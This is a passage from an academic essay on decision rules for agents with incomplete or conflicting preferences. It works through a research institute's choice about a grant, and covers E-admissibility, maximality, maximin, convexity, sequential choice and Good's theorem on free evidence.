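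Arlegi and colleagues think that the agent may still want to avoid the choice. Their example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to decide which of her two children will be killed. She would surely rather not have had the choice, and neither regret nor the effort of thinking explains this well. The argument is persuasive when the decision is terrible, but less so for the institute, whose staff may find it unpleasant to choose between two good projects but would hardly give up either one to avoid the discomfort. The formula for G(M), which subtracts a full point on both functions, would need further justification in a case like this.

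They distinguish two forms of the aversion. In the intrinsic form, any unranked pair makes a menu worse, while in the instrumental form a pair does so only if the agent might choose one of its members. The instrumental form better suits a vegetarian who cannot rank chicken against turkey, since she has no reason to mind seeing both on a menu that also offers a vegetarian meal. Both forms lead the institute to decline the grant if its conflict is permanent, because the trial and the survey are unranked and it might choose either. The forms differ if the new money can pay only for two projects that are worse than the survey on both functions but unranked against each other. The intrinsic form then counts against accepting, while the instrumental form leaves the institute indifferent.

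Arlegi and colleagues also show that one agent can both value flexibility and dislike indecision, as long as these attitudes concern different pairs of options. Extra options improve a menu if the agent expects to be able to rank them in time, and can make it worse if the agent expects never to rank them. This avoids Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's result, which Arlegi and colleagues trace to the assumption that keeping more options open will eventually remove the agent's doubt.

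Suppose the institute in the grant case expects a pilot study to settle whether the trial is better than the survey, but expects never to be able to rank basic theory against either. It would then want a grant that could fund only the trial, and would like the grant less if it could also fund basic theory. Whether the institute prefers this more flexible grant to no grant depends on the form of its aversion to later indecision. In the intrinsic form, adding basic theory to the survey makes the menu worse, and adding the trial as well makes it worse again, because the trial and basic theory are permanently unranked. If the institute's preferences between menus are transitive, it must then decline the flexible grant. In the instrumental form, adding basic theory to the survey still makes the menu worse, but then adding the trial improves it, so the rule does not determine whether the institute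 should accept.

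## Which functions belong in the set, and whether they share a scale

So far the verdict on the grant has changed mainly with the institute's decision rule. Under a fixed rule, it can also change with which utility functions are in the set, how the agent measures them, and whether their averages count as admissible. The numerical cases below are worked examples, except those credited to named authors.

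### One more function

E-admissibility requires the institute to accept the free grant when its set contains only u₁ and u₂. Suppose the trustees also care about independence from donors, so they add a function u₃ on which declining is worth 3 and every plan that begins with accepting is worth 1. On u₃, a survey done with the foundation's money in the bank is a different outcome from one done without it. Declining is best on u₃, so the institute may now decline. It may also still accept, because the best plans on u₁ and u₂ begin with accepting.

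Without u₃ in the set, maximality and interval dominance permit the institute to decline the free grant but require it to accept if the offer includes a bonus of 0.1. With u₃ in the set, both rules permit it to decline even the offer with the bonus, however much the bonus is worth on u₁ and u₂.

Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, adding utility functions to the set never makes a permitted option forbidden. Adding even one, however, can make a required option merely permitted.

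The size of the bonus needed to overturn a preference for declining varies between functions. If a function ranks the survey highest but gives no weight to where the money comes from, declining only ties with accepting and then finishing the survey, so even the smallest bonus makes accepting required again. On u₃, declining remains best until the bonus is worth 2 on u₃'s own scale.

Under maximin, adding a function can make a forbidden option required. At a cost of 0.1, maximin forbids the institute to accept. If we add a function for urgent health needs, on which the trial is worth 3 after the cost and the other plans are worth at most 0.5, the score of declining drops from 2 to at most 0.5. The trial is now worth (3.9, 0.9, 3) and scores 0.9, so maximin requires the institute to accept.

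### Grounds for leaving a function out

If one function can make it permissible for an agent to decline a resource, the agent needs a principle for deciding which functions to admit. It cannot exclude u₃ for being improbable or unimportant, because the functions in the set have no weights.

Seidenfeld and colleagues represent the agent by the set of all utility functions that agree with the agent's strict preferences. A function agrees if it ranks one option above another whenever the agent strictly prefers the first. So u₃ is excluded if the institute strictly prefers finishing the survey with the grant in the bank to finishing it without, and may stay otherwise.

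The agent excludes functions averse to the resource because it already prefers having the resource. That preference concerns a very simple comparison, in which the project is the same and only the money differs. An institute may be sure about that comparison and still be unable to rank the trial against the survey, so the exclusion need not be circular.

The same test excludes the function that values all outcomes equally. This function never reverses a preference, and Seidenfeld and colleagues say that it "almost agrees" with every set of preferences. But if it were in the set, E-admissibility would permit every option, because all options tie for best on it. Maximality would also permit every option, because none could be better than another on every function.

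Levi's approach relies on the agent's commitments. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006), the evidence determines which probability functions are permissible, given a commitment that the agent can revise about how to respond to evidence. Value commitments similarly limit the utility functions. A charter that obliges the trustees to build up the institute's funds would rule out u₃. If no commitment rules it out, Levi's view favours keeping it, since he thinks rationality should lead agents to rule out less.

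Under both tests, a set of beliefs is easier to narrow than a set of values. New evidence can remove a probability function that makes the foundation likely to interfere with the research. But to remove u₃, the institute has to find an existing preference or commitment that rules it out, or change its mind.

### Multiplying a function by ten

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents over options and lotteries. A rule that depends only on the agent's preferences should therefore give the same verdict after either change.

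Multiplying one of the utility functions by 10 doesn't change which options maximality permits. If u(y) > u(x), then 10u(y) > 10u(x), so an option that was better on every function still is. E-admissibility is also unaffected, because each function has the same best options as before. This remains true if the set includes weighted averages of the functions, since every weighted average of 10u₁ and u₂ is a positive multiple of some weighted average of u₁ and u₂. Bewley's inertia condition is unaffected too, because it compares options one function at a time.

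Maximin and interval dominance compare values across functions and fail this test. In the table, each option has a single outcome, and "permitted" means declining the gain is also permitted.

| Values | Gain | No gain | Maximality | Maximin | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| First function times ten | (10, 3) | (20, 2) | Permitted | Required | Permitted |
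| Original | (5, 6) | (3, 4) | Required | Required | Required |
| Second function times ten | (5, 60) | (3, 40) | Required | Required | Permitted |

In the first pair, the gain has a lowest value of 1 and no gain has a lowest value of 2, so maximin forbids the gain. After the change, these values are 3 and 2, so maximin requires the gain. In the second pair, the lowest value of the gain is 5 and the highest value of no gain is 4, so interval dominance requires the gain. After the change, the highest value of no gain is 40, and the agent may decline the gain, even though it is better on both functions before and after the change.

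Moving the zero point can have the same effect. Adding 5 to the first function turns the first pair into (6, 3) and (7, 2), and maximin again requires the gain. Adding constants doesn't affect minimax regret, but multiplication can. Minimax regret is indifferent between the options in the first pair, since each has a greatest regret of 1. Multiplying the first function by ten raises the gain's greatest regret to 10, so minimax regret forbids the gain while maximin requires it.

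### What could fix a common scale?

This problem does not arise for an agent with one utility function and several probabilities. Troffaes, for instance, measures all gains on one fixed utility scale, so expected values under different probabilities are comparable. An agent with unsettled values has several utility functions, so a common scale must come from another source.

One proposal is to rescale every function so that the worst option has value 0 and the best has value 1. Maximin's verdict on a gain can then depend on an option nobody would take. With only the first pair in the table on the menu, the gain becomes (0, 1) and no gain becomes (1, 0), so maximin is indifferent. Adding a useless option worth (0, 2) on the original functions makes the gain (0.5, 1) and no gain (1, 0), so maximin requires the gain. If the useless option is worth (1, 0) instead, the gain becomes (0, 1) and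 no gain becomes (1, 2/3), so maximin forbids the gain.

The agent could avoid this by using the best and worst of all conceivable outcomes. Seidenfeld and colleagues standardise in this way, adding an artificial best prize and an artificial worst prize that every function ranks highest and lowest. They do this for a mathematical reason, to keep the values in the set within bounds, and do not claim that the best prize is equally good on every function.

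For their agent whose functions place a middling prize everywhere between the worst and the best, changing the scale changes how maximin ranks the options, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. If the worst prize is 0 and the best is 1, the values of the middling prize come arbitrarily close to 0. Maximin then ranks even a 1% chance of the best prize, which is worth 0.01, above the middling prize. If the worst prize is 0 and the middling one is 1, the best prize is worth more than 1 on every function, but sometimes only barely. A 99% chance of it has values down to about 0.99, so maximin now ranks the middling prize higher.

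Money can also serve as a common scale. The rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose measures a lottery, under each utility function, by the sure sum of money that is equally good, and multiplying the function by ten does not change that sum. But this works only if every function in the set ranks more money above less, which excludes functions like u₃. Using the rule therefore means assuming part of what an agent deciding whether to acquire money would want to know.

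A paper co-written by the economist Rubinstein (2017) derives the scale from the agent's overall preference. The agent has several criteria, each of which only ranks the options. Its overall preference is convex if the agent prefers b to a whenever, for each criterion, some option ranks below b on that criterion but is still preferred to a. Under general conditions, a strict preference of this kind is equivalent to maximising the lowest value across suitably chosen utility functions, one for each criterion. So an agent that already has a complete preference may act as if its criteria shared a scale. The result does not determine which scale an undecided agent should adopt.

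The agent might also adopt weights. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* argues that someone who cares about several values, and can choose at random between policies, has reason to maximise some weighted sum of them. Weights settle how a unit on one function compares with a unit on another, and they give the agent a complete ranking. But the argument doesn't single out one set of weights, and different sets may favour different projects.

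To apply maximin to conflicting values, the institute must be able to say how much practical benefit equals a given amount of understanding. Otherwise, it has no basis for judging which value is lower. But if it can say this, it could also add the two values up, so it needs a reason for looking only at the lower one.

### Do averages count?

Suppose an agent can take one of two specialised resources, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) on u₁ and u₂, or an all-purpose one worth (0.6, 0.6). If only u₁ and u₂ are admissible, E-admissibility forbids the all-purpose resource because it is best on neither. Under an average that gives u₁ weight w and u₂ weight 1 − w, the three resources are worth w, 1 − w and 0.6. The all-purpose resource is best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, so E-admissibility permits it if the set contains one of those averages. Maximality permits it whether or not the set contains them,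 and maximin requires it if u₁ and u₂ share a scale.

Adding the averages permits the agent to take a resource here, but in the grant case with a cost of 1 it permitted the institute to decline one. Convexity, the requirement that the set contain all its averages, therefore has no general bias for or against gaining resources.

Levi argues for convexity using an example in which two wartime allies disagree. George ranks staying the course first and leaving at once last, Tony ranks them the other way round, and both put a phased withdrawal in the middle. If each scores his best option 1 and his worst 0, the compromise is "second worst" when both score it below 0.5 and "second best" when both score it at least 0.5. No weighted average of their scores ranks a second-worst compromise first, but an equally weighted average always ranks a second-best one first or joint first. Levi thinks second-worst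 compromises should be forbidden and second-best ones permitted, and convexity gives this result.

He doesn't draw the line in quite the right place when he treats being second worst as both necessary and sufficient for exclusion. If George scores the compromise 0.7 and Tony scores it 0.2, it is not second worst, but still no average ranks it first. At equal weights, the compromise is worth 0.45 and each of the other options is worth 0.5. When neither man ranks the compromise joint first, some average ranks it first, possibly tied, exactly when the two scores add up to at least 1. This correction is small and doesn't undermine the reason for wanting such a line.

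Levi's other argument starts from what George and Tony agree on. If they differ only in their probabilities, the functions that preserve all their shared comparisons, including those between lotteries, are the weighted averages of their expected utilities. Someone who suspends judgement between the two views has no reason to reject any of these averages, but could do so if the set were not required to be convex.

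Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish objected, citing their 1989 theorem, which rules out such compromises when two people differ in both beliefs and values. Levi accepts the theorem but applies convexity to probabilities and utilities separately. The set must then also contain the crossed pairs, which combine George's probabilities with Tony's utilities and Tony's probabilities with George's utilities.

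Including crossed pairs in the set can change whether accepting a gain is required. Suppose a donation will fund the trial if a panel favours applied work, and basic theory if it does not. Relative to no donation, one director values the trial at 1 and basic theory at −1, and thinks the panel is 90% likely to favour applied work. The other director has the opposite values and thinks the panel is 10% likely to favour it. Each director's expected utility from the donation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so with only the two original pairs in the set, both E-admissibility and maximality require accepting. Each crossed pair combines one director's probabilities with the other's values and gives the donation an expected utility of −0.8, so adding these pairs makes declining permissible under both rules.

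Levi defends this by separating beliefs from values. He argues that evidence should determine beliefs, so a disagreement about values should not affect which probabilities are permissible. Seidenfeld and colleagues derive both beliefs and values from preferences, and their 1995 paper calls restricting the shared preferences to save convexity "a move we are not willing to make". Levi's position seems more natural for a single agent. The directors agree only because each thinks the other is wrong about the panel, but an agent with no settled view about the panel or the projects has no reason to tie particular beliefs to particular values.

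The two sides once agreed that the set should be convex when only beliefs or only values are unsettled. The 1995 paper endorses a convex set of utilities for an agent with definite probabilities, such as the institute. In 2003, Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, assumed a single utility function because convexity was "not controversial" in that case. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane later disputed convexity even there, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*.

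Their example has two experts, both doctors, and a patient who may be allergic to a drug. The first treatment yields 1 if the patient is not allergic, and the second yields 1 if the patient is. For a fee of 0.01, a third plan uses the second treatment if it is sunny and the first if it is cloudy. Expert 1 puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2, while expert 2 puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the weather and the allergy are independent.

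| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second treatment | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pay, then follow the weather | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose the third plan, yet it is best under the average of their probabilities. Averaging makes sunshine and allergy correlated, which both experts reject, and raises the probability of allergy given sunshine from 0.5 to 0.56. Convexity thus permits the agent to buy irrelevant information. In Levi's terms the third plan is second best, since it scores 0.75 for each expert when the treatments are scored 0 and 1, so his criterion has to permit it.

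A defender of averaging could say that the weather is relevant to someone who doesn't know which expert to trust, because sunshine supports expert 2, who expected it and also thinks an allergy more likely. But Levi denies that probability functions are true or false, so he cannot treat sunshine as evidence that one of them is right. The example also depends on choosing a whole plan at once. In the step-by-step version, Seidenfeld and colleagues reject paying for the weather report whether or not the set is convex, and they believe Levi would too.

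*On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* finds that the kind of irrelevance judgement behind this example has very strong consequences, which might support E-admissibility over rules based on pairwise comparisons. But the argument against averaging is about beliefs. Averaging u₁ and u₂ while the probabilities stay fixed creates no correlation between events, so the example gives the institute no reason to leave the averages out.

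Under E-admissibility, an agent's choices can reveal which averages its set contains. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that any two different sets of probabilities lead to different permitted choices from some finite menu. A test for a probability of one half offers the agent a sure 0.5, a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs and a bet that pays 1 if it does not. All three are permitted only if one half is in the set, because at any other probability one of the bets is worth more than 0.5. An all-purpose resource worth 0.5 under each of two utility functions tests for their equal average in the same way.

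### Exactly opposed functions

The equal average matters most when two functions are exact opposites. Suppose an agent cannot decide whether a proposed dam would be good or bad. One function assigns 1 to the dam and 0 to no dam, and the other reverses these values. The dam has a 50% chance of approval. The agent is offered enough influence over the vote to raise that chance to 60% or lower it to 40%.

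Influence over the dam is an all-round gain, since any utility function that is not indifferent about the dam favours pushing for it or against it. Under two opposed utility functions, declining the influence is worth (0.5, 0.5), pushing for the dam (0.6, 0.4), and pushing against it (0.4, 0.6). If the set contains only these two functions, E-admissibility requires the agent to accept the influence and use it, because declining is not best under either.

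Maximality permits the agent to decline the influence, even if it could settle the vote. Whatever raises one function lowers the other by the same amount, so no option is better on both, and maximality excludes nothing. Randomising doesn't change this, because a fair toss between the two campaigns leaves the chance of approval at 50%.

The requirement under E-admissibility no longer holds if the set contains the equal average, which is indifferent between all outcomes. The same was true for the agent that faced three equally likely outcomes. Excluding that average restores the requirement but makes the set non-convex, so Levi's convexity condition conflicts here with the usual exclusion of the indifferent function.

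The case changes if both functions also rank more money above less, to the same degree. Their equal average then ranks outcomes by money alone. Since that function is not indifferent to everything, the agent has no reason to exclude it from the set. The influence is then no longer an all-round gain, because it does nothing for someone who cares only about money. E-admissibility therefore permits the agent to decline the influence at any price, even when it is free.

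## Whether the agent chooses whole plans or one step at a time

When E-admissibility requires the institute to accept the grant, it does so by comparing complete plans, such as "accept, then run the trial" and "decline". This assumes that accepting today also settles what the institute does next year. But an unconditional grant doesn't commit the institute to a project. It will choose one when the money arrives, and its two utility functions will still rank the projects differently.

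An agent that chooses one step at a time starts from the last decision and works backwards. It asks which options its rule will permit then, and treats those as the possible results of the earlier act. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates this with Odysseus. He would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board, but he knows that their song would make him jump into the sea, so he has himself tied to the mast. The institute's difficulty is that its own rule will permit more than one option when the money arrives, not that it will lose its reason as Odysseus would.

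### The grant case, one step at a time

Once the institute has accepted, E-admissibility rules out the survey and permits either the trial or basic theory. Accepting is therefore worth 4 or 1 on u₁, depending on which project follows, and declining is worth 2. The same holds on u₂ with the projects reversed. Accepting would be worth 4 on u₁ if u₁ alone determined the later choice, and 4 on u₂ if u₂ alone determined it. Each function favours the grant under its own assumption, but the two assumptions cannot both be true.

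A rule for single choices must be extended to handle an act with several possible values on the same function. Bradley and Steele propose that one act beats another on a function only if its lowest possible value there is above the other's highest. Maximality then excludes an act if some single rival beats it on every function, and E-admissibility permits an act if there is a function on which no rival beats it. On u₁, accepting the grant may yield 1 or 4 and declining yields 2, so neither act beats the other. Declining is now permitted, so accepting is permitted but no longer required.

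Maximality, too, no longer requires accepting every bonus when the institute chooses one step at a time. Under plan choice, any bonus makes accepting required, since the institute can plan to take the money and finish the survey. A step-by-step institute cannot be sure it will finish the survey, because its rule will also permit the trial and basic theory. With a bonus of 0.1, each of these is worth only 1.1 on one of the functions. Accepting becomes required only when the bonus exceeds 1.

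| Rule | Free grant: plan choice | Free grant: step by step | Bonus of 0.1: plan choice | Bonus of 0.1: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Required | Permitted | Required | Permitted |
| E-admissibility, then security | Required | Forbidden | Required | Forbidden |
| Maximality | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Permitted |
| Interval dominance | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Permitted |
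| Maximin | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Required |

Maximin is the only rule in the table that still requires the institute to take the bonus, because an institute that follows maximin knows it will finish the survey.

The second row shows the largest change. When the agent chooses whole plans, declining is not E-admissible, so Levi's security step never considers it. When the agent chooses one step at a time, declining is E-admissible, and the security step selects it because its lowest value is 2, compared with 1 for accepting. An institute that applies E-admissibility and then security must therefore accept a free grant if it can bind its later choice, and refuse it otherwise.

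Minimax regret can also change from requiring a free gain to forbidding it. Suppose the grant could pay for a small trial, worth (3, 0.5), or a large one, worth (5, −1), and the survey remains available at (2, 2). With all three on the menu, the greatest regret is 2 for the small trial and 3 for each of the others, so the institute would run the small trial. Looking ahead, it sees a choice between declining, which leads to the survey, and accepting, which leads to the small trial. In that comparison the survey has a regret of 1 and the small trial 1.5, so the institute declines. (This assumes that it measures regret only against results it expects to reach.)

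Under E-admissibility, the institute is again required to take the grant if it can commit itself now to either project, but not if it will choose the project later, even if it can predict that choice. Suppose the application form asks which project the money is for and holds applicants to their answer. The institute then compares the survey, the trial and basic theory all at once, and declining is best on neither function, so it must accept. If the institute can instead decide later but is certain that it will run the trial, accepting is worth (4, 1), declining is still best on u₂, and both are permitted.

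An all-round gain loses its special status in the same way. Once the agent with three equally likely outcomes has accepted, it may raise any one of them to 40%. This is worth 1.2 or 0.9 on each function, depending on which outcome it raises, while declining is worth 1, so E-admissibility no longer requires the agent to accept. An agent that chooses one step at a time is required to accept a gain only if everything it might do with the gain is better than declining on every function. The grant would meet this condition if the two projects were worth (4, 2.5) and (2.5, 4).

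### Good's theorem on free evidence

Philosophers have studied this problem mostly in cases where the agent gains evidence. Evidence resembles a grant because it adds new plans without removing any old ones. An agent that learns something before it decides can still do whatever it would have done without the evidence, and it can also let its act depend on what it learned.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent with one probability function and one utility function never loses, in expectation, by learning free evidence before it acts. Evidence is free if learning it doesn't change the available acts or the utilities of their outcomes. The agent must also update by conditionalisation, which means that after learning E, its probability for any hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given E. Learning is strictly better if it might change which act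 the agent chooses.

To see why, suppose the agent will learn which of several possibilities E₁, E₂, … is true. Let f(j, k) be the probability of Eₖ multiplied by the expected utility of act j given Eₖ. An agent that acts in ignorance must use the same act throughout, so it gets

the maximum over j of the sum over k of f(j, k).

An agent that learns first can choose a separate act for each k, so it gets

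the sum over k of the maximum over j of f(j, k).

The second quantity is at least as large as the first. If j₀ is the best act in ignorance, then for each k the maximum of f(j, k) over j is at least f(j₀, k), and summing over k gives the result.

Bradley and Steele give a simple example. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, which gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If the agent doesn't know which urn was selected, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it learns the urn first, it bets when the urn is X and declines when it is Y, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

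Some evidence that seems free is not free in Good's sense, because learning it changes the utilities. If a friend reveals who committed the murder in *Murder on the Orient Express*, for example, reading the novel becomes duller. Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalisation, as Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*. An agent that is uncertain about this can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. So even an agent with a single utility function can have reason to avoid learning if it doesn't trust its later self. With several functions, such distrust can arise even when the later self makes no mistake.

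### Two urns with unknown contents

Now suppose the agent knows only that there are ten black and ten white marbles in total, with ten marbles in each urn. Let x be the share of black marbles in urn X, so that the share in urn Y is 1 − x. The agent has no information about x and admits every value from 0 to 1. (With ten marbles, only multiples of 0.1 are possible, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The bet is worth 4x − 1 if the coin selects X and 3 − 4x if it selects Y. Before learning anything, the agent gives black a probability of exactly one half. The two values of the bet average to 1 for every x, so the agent values the bet at 1 on every function in its set.

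If the agent then learns that the coin selected urn X, its probability for black becomes x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. The same happens if it learns that the coin selected Y. Either answer turns a definite probability into a completely indefinite one, which statisticians call dilation. This happens because the chance of black depends heavily on which urn was selected, but the agent can't tell which urn makes black more likely.

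Under maximin, the agent would refuse the bet after learning either answer, since refusing is worth 0 and the bet could be worth −1. It can foresee this, so learning is worth 0 to it. If it can stay ignorant for a fee of δ, it will bet, and ignorance is worth 1 − δ. A step-by-step maximin agent therefore pays any fee below 1 to avoid free evidence. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld analysed a similar problem in their 2008 article *Is Ignorance Bliss?*

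An agent may prefer not to learn even when learning has the higher expected value under every probability function in its set. Each is an ordinary probability function, so Good's theorem applies to it, and learning has an expected value of 1 or more under each function alone. Bradley and Steele answer the argument that a reasonable rule should therefore recommend learning by describing the set as a committee. Mrs Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is certain that they are all in Y. Mrs Black wants to learn so that the committee can bet on X and refuse on Y, while Mr White wants to learn so that it can do the opposite. They agree only that learning would be best if the member giving the opinion made the later decision alone. If the committee settles disagreements by maximin, both know that it will refuse the bet after either answer, so both think it better to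 pay to avoid learning.

An agent that could disregard the answer would not need to pay. It would learn which urn the coin had selected and bet anyway, with an expected value of 1. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even information relevant to what it is predicting, because ignoring it avoids dilation. Bradley and Steele also think that a sensible person would ignore useless evidence rather than pay to avoid it. But a maximin agent that chooses step by step will not ignore the answer. Once it knows the urn, it finds the bet too risky and has no reason to act on its earlier evaluation.

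### Why maximality always permits learning

Under maximality, the committee may bet or refuse after learning whether the urn is X or Y, because neither option is better on every function. Mrs Black values a bet at 3 on X and −1 on Y, and refusing at 0. With each urn equally likely, learning is worth 1.5 to her if the committee then bets only on X, 1 if it bets on either urn, 0 if it always refuses, and −0.5 if it bets only on Y. Paying a fee of δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ, which lies inside that range for any fee below 1.5. For such fees, neither learning nor staying ignorant is better on her function regardless of what the committee does later, so maximality permits both.

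Maximality permits learning here, and Bradley and Steele prove that it always does. Take any probability function in the set, and suppose the agent learns some evidence. No other act can be better on every function than the act this function now ranks highest, so maximality permits that act. This is true whatever the evidence, so the agent's later choices could always be the ones this function ranks highest. By Good's theorem, learning and then choosing this way is worth at least as much on this function as the best act without learning. So on this function, choosing without learning cannot be worth more than every value that learning might have. Since this holds for every function, maximality never excludes learning. The same argument works for E-admissibility.

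Bradley and Steele use the result to resolve a conflict among three claims: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, incomplete preferences are not irrational, and every plausible rule for incomplete preferences sometimes allows an agent to pay. They replace the first claim with a weaker one, that a rule should never *require* an agent to avoid free evidence. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this standard, but maximin does not.

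The weaker standard still allows some odd behaviour. Maximality permits a larger fee for ignorance than maximin does, up to 1.5 instead of 1. An agent that paid 1.4 and then bet would have an expected value of −0.4 on every function, whereas learning the answer and refusing the bet would have given it 0. The rule permits this payment because, on Mrs Black's function, the committee might bet on the wrong urn and refuse on the right one. The rule does not imply that this is likely, but it gives the agent no way to discount the possibility.

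### From evidence to larger menus

Bradley and Steele treat the case of one utility function and several probabilities. They expect the result to hold for sets of utilities as well but do not prove it. The derivation below adapts their proof to larger menus and does not come from their paper.

Suppose the agent will choose from a finite menu M if it declines, and from a finite menu M′ that contains M if it accepts. It expects to use the same decision rule and the same set of admissible utility functions when it makes that later choice. Let u be any function in the set.

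- The option that u ranks highest in M′ is permitted after accepting, under both E-admissibility and maximality. The highest possible value of accepting on u is therefore max u over M′.
- Nothing the agent does after declining can be worth more on u than max u over M, which is no greater than max u over M′.
- So declining does not beat accepting on u, because its lowest possible value cannot exceed the highest possible value of accepting.

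This is true of every u, so neither rule forbids a free gain. Interval dominance doesn't either, since it also permits the option each function ranks highest and has a stricter condition for excluding options. The derivation for E-admissibility and maximality never compares values across functions, so it needs no common scale. In that derivation, u can also be the expected utility given by a pair of a probability and a utility function.

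It does depend on comparing ranges. An agent that judged accepting by the lowest value in its range would value the grant at 1 on both functions and refuse it, much like the agent that fears later indecision. An agent that thought its two possible later choices equally likely would value the grant at 2.5 on both functions and have to accept. Under E-admissibility, with the same set of functions and the same options, accepting the grant can therefore be permitted, forbidden or required, depending only on how the agent treats its uncertainty about its later choice. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) reaches a related conclusion about Seidenfeld's earlier argument on sequential decisions. It identifies the critical issue as how to model future choices between branches to which the agent is "indifferent".

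Bradley and Steele use ranges because this is the most permissive plausible treatment. That suits their purpose of finding out whether even the most permissive rule ever requires paying to stay ignorant. It is less suitable as advice to an institute that knows how its boards have chosen in the past. If past boards chose applied projects a fraction r of the time, and the current one is likely to do the same, accepting the grant is worth 1 + 3r on u₁ and 4 − 3r on u₂. Both are above 2 when r is between one third and two thirds. An institute with such a record should take the grant under any of the permissive rules, even if it has not settled its conflict.

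### Paying to lose an option

When the agent chooses one step at a time, maximin still permits accepting the free grant, as it does under plan choice, provided nothing happens between accepting the money and spending it. This can change if the agent learns something, or a coin lands, before choosing how to spend the money.

*Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives an example adapted from Seidenfeld. The agent's probability for an event E ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and a coin is tossed independently of E. Suppose first that the coin is fair. The agent can buy a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E occurs, or if it lands tails and E does not occur. Alternatively, the agent can pay 0.35, see how the coin lands, and then choose between a bet on E, a bet against E and a sure 0.4.

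The ticket is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of E, because the coin makes the agent equally likely to bet for E or against it. Subtracting the price leaves 0.10. In the cheaper arrangement, once the coin has landed, the agent faces the three acts from the earlier comparison of E-admissibility and maximin. Maximin again selects the sure 0.4, which leaves a sure 0.05 after the price.

A maximin agent that chooses step by step therefore buys the ticket. But the cheaper arrangement offers everything the ticket does, since the agent could bet on E after heads and against E after tails, which would be worth 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. The agent pays 0.05 more to avoid seeing the coin and then having a choice, even though the coin reveals nothing about E.

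Kikuti and colleagues also let the chance of heads vary between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest value of the ticket then falls to 0.45, which leaves 0.05, and the two arrangements tie under maximin. They still find the rule's behaviour "somewhat strange", because it rejects each bet once the coin has landed but accepts a ticket that combines the same two bets.

The institute can get into the same position. Suppose the grant comes with a fair coin toss that selects either the trial or basic theory. If the institute has to run the selected project, the arrangement is worth 2.5 on both functions. Suppose the foundation also lets it return to the survey after the toss. A maximin institute then returns to the survey whichever project the coin selects, so the arrangement is worth only 2 on both functions.

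An institute that applies maximin step by step would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to have the survey removed before the toss. Keeping the survey as a fallback is a free gain, but step-by-step maximin forbids it. If the institute chose a whole plan instead, the fallback would do no harm, because the best plan is to toss the coin and never use the survey. E-admissibility and maximality permit the institute either to keep the fallback or to remove it, because both the survey and the selected project are still permitted after the toss.

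### Giving up independence or giving up completeness

Bradley and Steele trace the difference between maximin and the permissive rules to the axioms each rule violates. Maximin ranks every pair of options but violates independence, while maximality satisfies independence but leaves some pairs unranked. They use a decision tree from a 1988 article by Seidenfeld to show that an agent will pay to avoid information if it chooses one step at a time, has a complete ranking, and reverses its preference between two options when each is mixed with a third.

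The institute under maximin has such a reversal. It prefers the survey to the trial, by 2 to 1, but it prefers the trial when a fair coin will decide between the chosen project, on heads, and basic theory, on tails. With the survey on heads, the gamble is worth (1.5, 3), with a lowest value of 1.5. With the trial on heads, it is worth (2.5, 2.5). If the institute must decide after seeing heads, it will choose the survey, so the gamble scores only 1.5 when judged before the toss. If it can decide before the toss, it will choose the trial and score 2.5. It would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to decide before the toss.

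Economists disagree about how much this counts against maximin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue against treating the usual choices between Ellsberg's urns as rational. If those choices are rational, they say, then so is avoiding information or being swayed by irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd. They suggest that people are habitually applying a rule of thumb that serves them well when someone else may be manipulating the odds, even though nobody is doing so in the laboratory experiments.

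Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that such implications only seem unreasonable and come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The coin toss suggests what such a trade-off can involve, since a maximin institute that chooses one step at a time can hold itself to a gamble it values only by refusing a fallback. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast for a similar reason, to guard against a later self driven mad by the sirens. The institute, however, has to guard against its own decision rule, which is hard to count in the rule's favour.

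Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature has not shown the Ellsberg choices to be rational responses to ambiguity, but draws a different lesson. Nehring thinks a rational agent aims at robustness, and that robust choice depends on context and may legitimately violate the standard consistency conditions. Agents are averse to ambiguity only when they insist on those conditions anyway, and Nehring considers this response "semi-rational". Levi's defence of E-admissibility is similar, since he also accepts that an option may be fit for choice in one menu and not in another.

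The objection about information is weaker against the permissive rules, because they allow an agent to avoid evidence or fallbacks but never require it to. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for incomplete preferences can do better. But this defence doesn't cover E-admissibility with Levi's security step, which requires an agent to refuse free money in the grant case, even though that case involves no coin or evidence.

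### Who controls the later choice?

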